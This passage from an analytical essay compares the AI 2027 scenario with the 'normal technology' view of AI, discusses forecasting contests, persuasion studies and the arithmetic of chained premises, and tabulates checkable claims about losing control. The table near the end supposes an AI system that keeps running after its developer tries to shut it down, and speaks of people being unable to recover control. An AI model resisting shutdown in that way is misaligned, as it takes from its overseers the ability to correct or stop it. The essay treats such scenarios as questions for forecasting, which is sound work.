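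Marcus's label fits the endings better than the chapters for 2025 and 2026, which have been reasonably accurate. But Kokotajlo and colleagues based those chapters largely on straight-line extrapolation, and warned that the effects of AI on AI research would make 2027 much less predictable. The claims about people losing control come after that point. The accuracy of the early chapters is therefore weak evidence for the later ones, especially since the 2022 tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risk.

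### AI as normal technology

The main rival view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and persuading organisations to change how they operate. They expect the largest effects to take decades. They also expect people to remain in control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI.

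Radiology supports forecasts that AI will replace human workers slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously surpass them. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Software development is evidence against these forecasts. Telling the Future reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May 2026.

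Their essay is less precise than *AI 2027*, because it gives a date only as loose as "decades" and few probabilities. It does make two checkable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will.

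The forecasting prediction is close to failing. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams of people. In "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", Ben Wilson found that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems were statistically tied. The people had been well ahead a year earlier. A tie doesn't falsify the prediction, but a similar gain by the AI systems over the next year would.

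Hackenburg and colleagues found in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026) that AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This undermines the idea that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. But giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests, so the exact prediction remains untested.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. So far, *AI 2027* has better predicted what AI can do and how much AI companies earn, while the normal-technology view may better predict how fast the rest of the economy changes. Neither has yet been properly tested on whether people could recover control.

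### Long chains of steps

Forecasts of disaster or safety often depend on several premises all being true. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from podcast interviews. The typical argument had five premises, and about three-quarters of the arguments left at least one unstated.

If an outcome requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the outcome has a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%.

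This arithmetic is correct but easy to misuse. Dividing a story into more steps lowers the final probability unless the estimates for each step rise to compensate, so almost anything can be made to look improbable. People also tend to estimate each step separately, although the steps may share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, making each step 98% likely, or slow, making each step 62% likely. Each step still has an average probability of 80%. But the whole chain has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 9% chance if it is slow, which averages 50% instead of the 33% you get by treating the steps as independent.

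Several routes can also lead to the same outcome. If there were three independent routes, each with a 33% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 70%. With three routes at 3% each, it would be 9%. If a shared cause made the routes always succeed or fail together, three would be no more likely to produce the outcome than one. Only 6% of the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues studied rested on more than one line of argument, but there may be other routes that the speakers did not describe.

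The probabilities of the three claims about outrunning, understanding and recovery should not simply be multiplied either, because each claim can be true without the others.

### What can be scored within five years

The claim about recovery is the hardest to turn into a forecast, because a claim that something will never happen has no date by which it can be confirmed. Forecasters can replace it with a narrower question, such as whether people regain control of a particular system within a year. The table sorts examples of each claim by what anyone could establish by the end of 2031.

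| Claim | Can be forecast and scored | Can only be modelled | Remains imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outrun people | Whether AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time; whether most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | How far self-improvement would go before it reached a limit | What a mind far beyond any person's would choose to do |
| People cannot understand them | Whether specialists can explain the hardest parts of the AI-found Navier–Stokes proof without AI's help | Whether machines' results would pile up faster than people could ever study them | Ideas that no person could grasp, however good the teacher |
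| People cannot recover | Whether an AI system keeps running for 30 days after its developer tries to shut it down | Whether dependence on AI would outlast elections, recessions and changes of leadership | A world in which nobody ever regains control |
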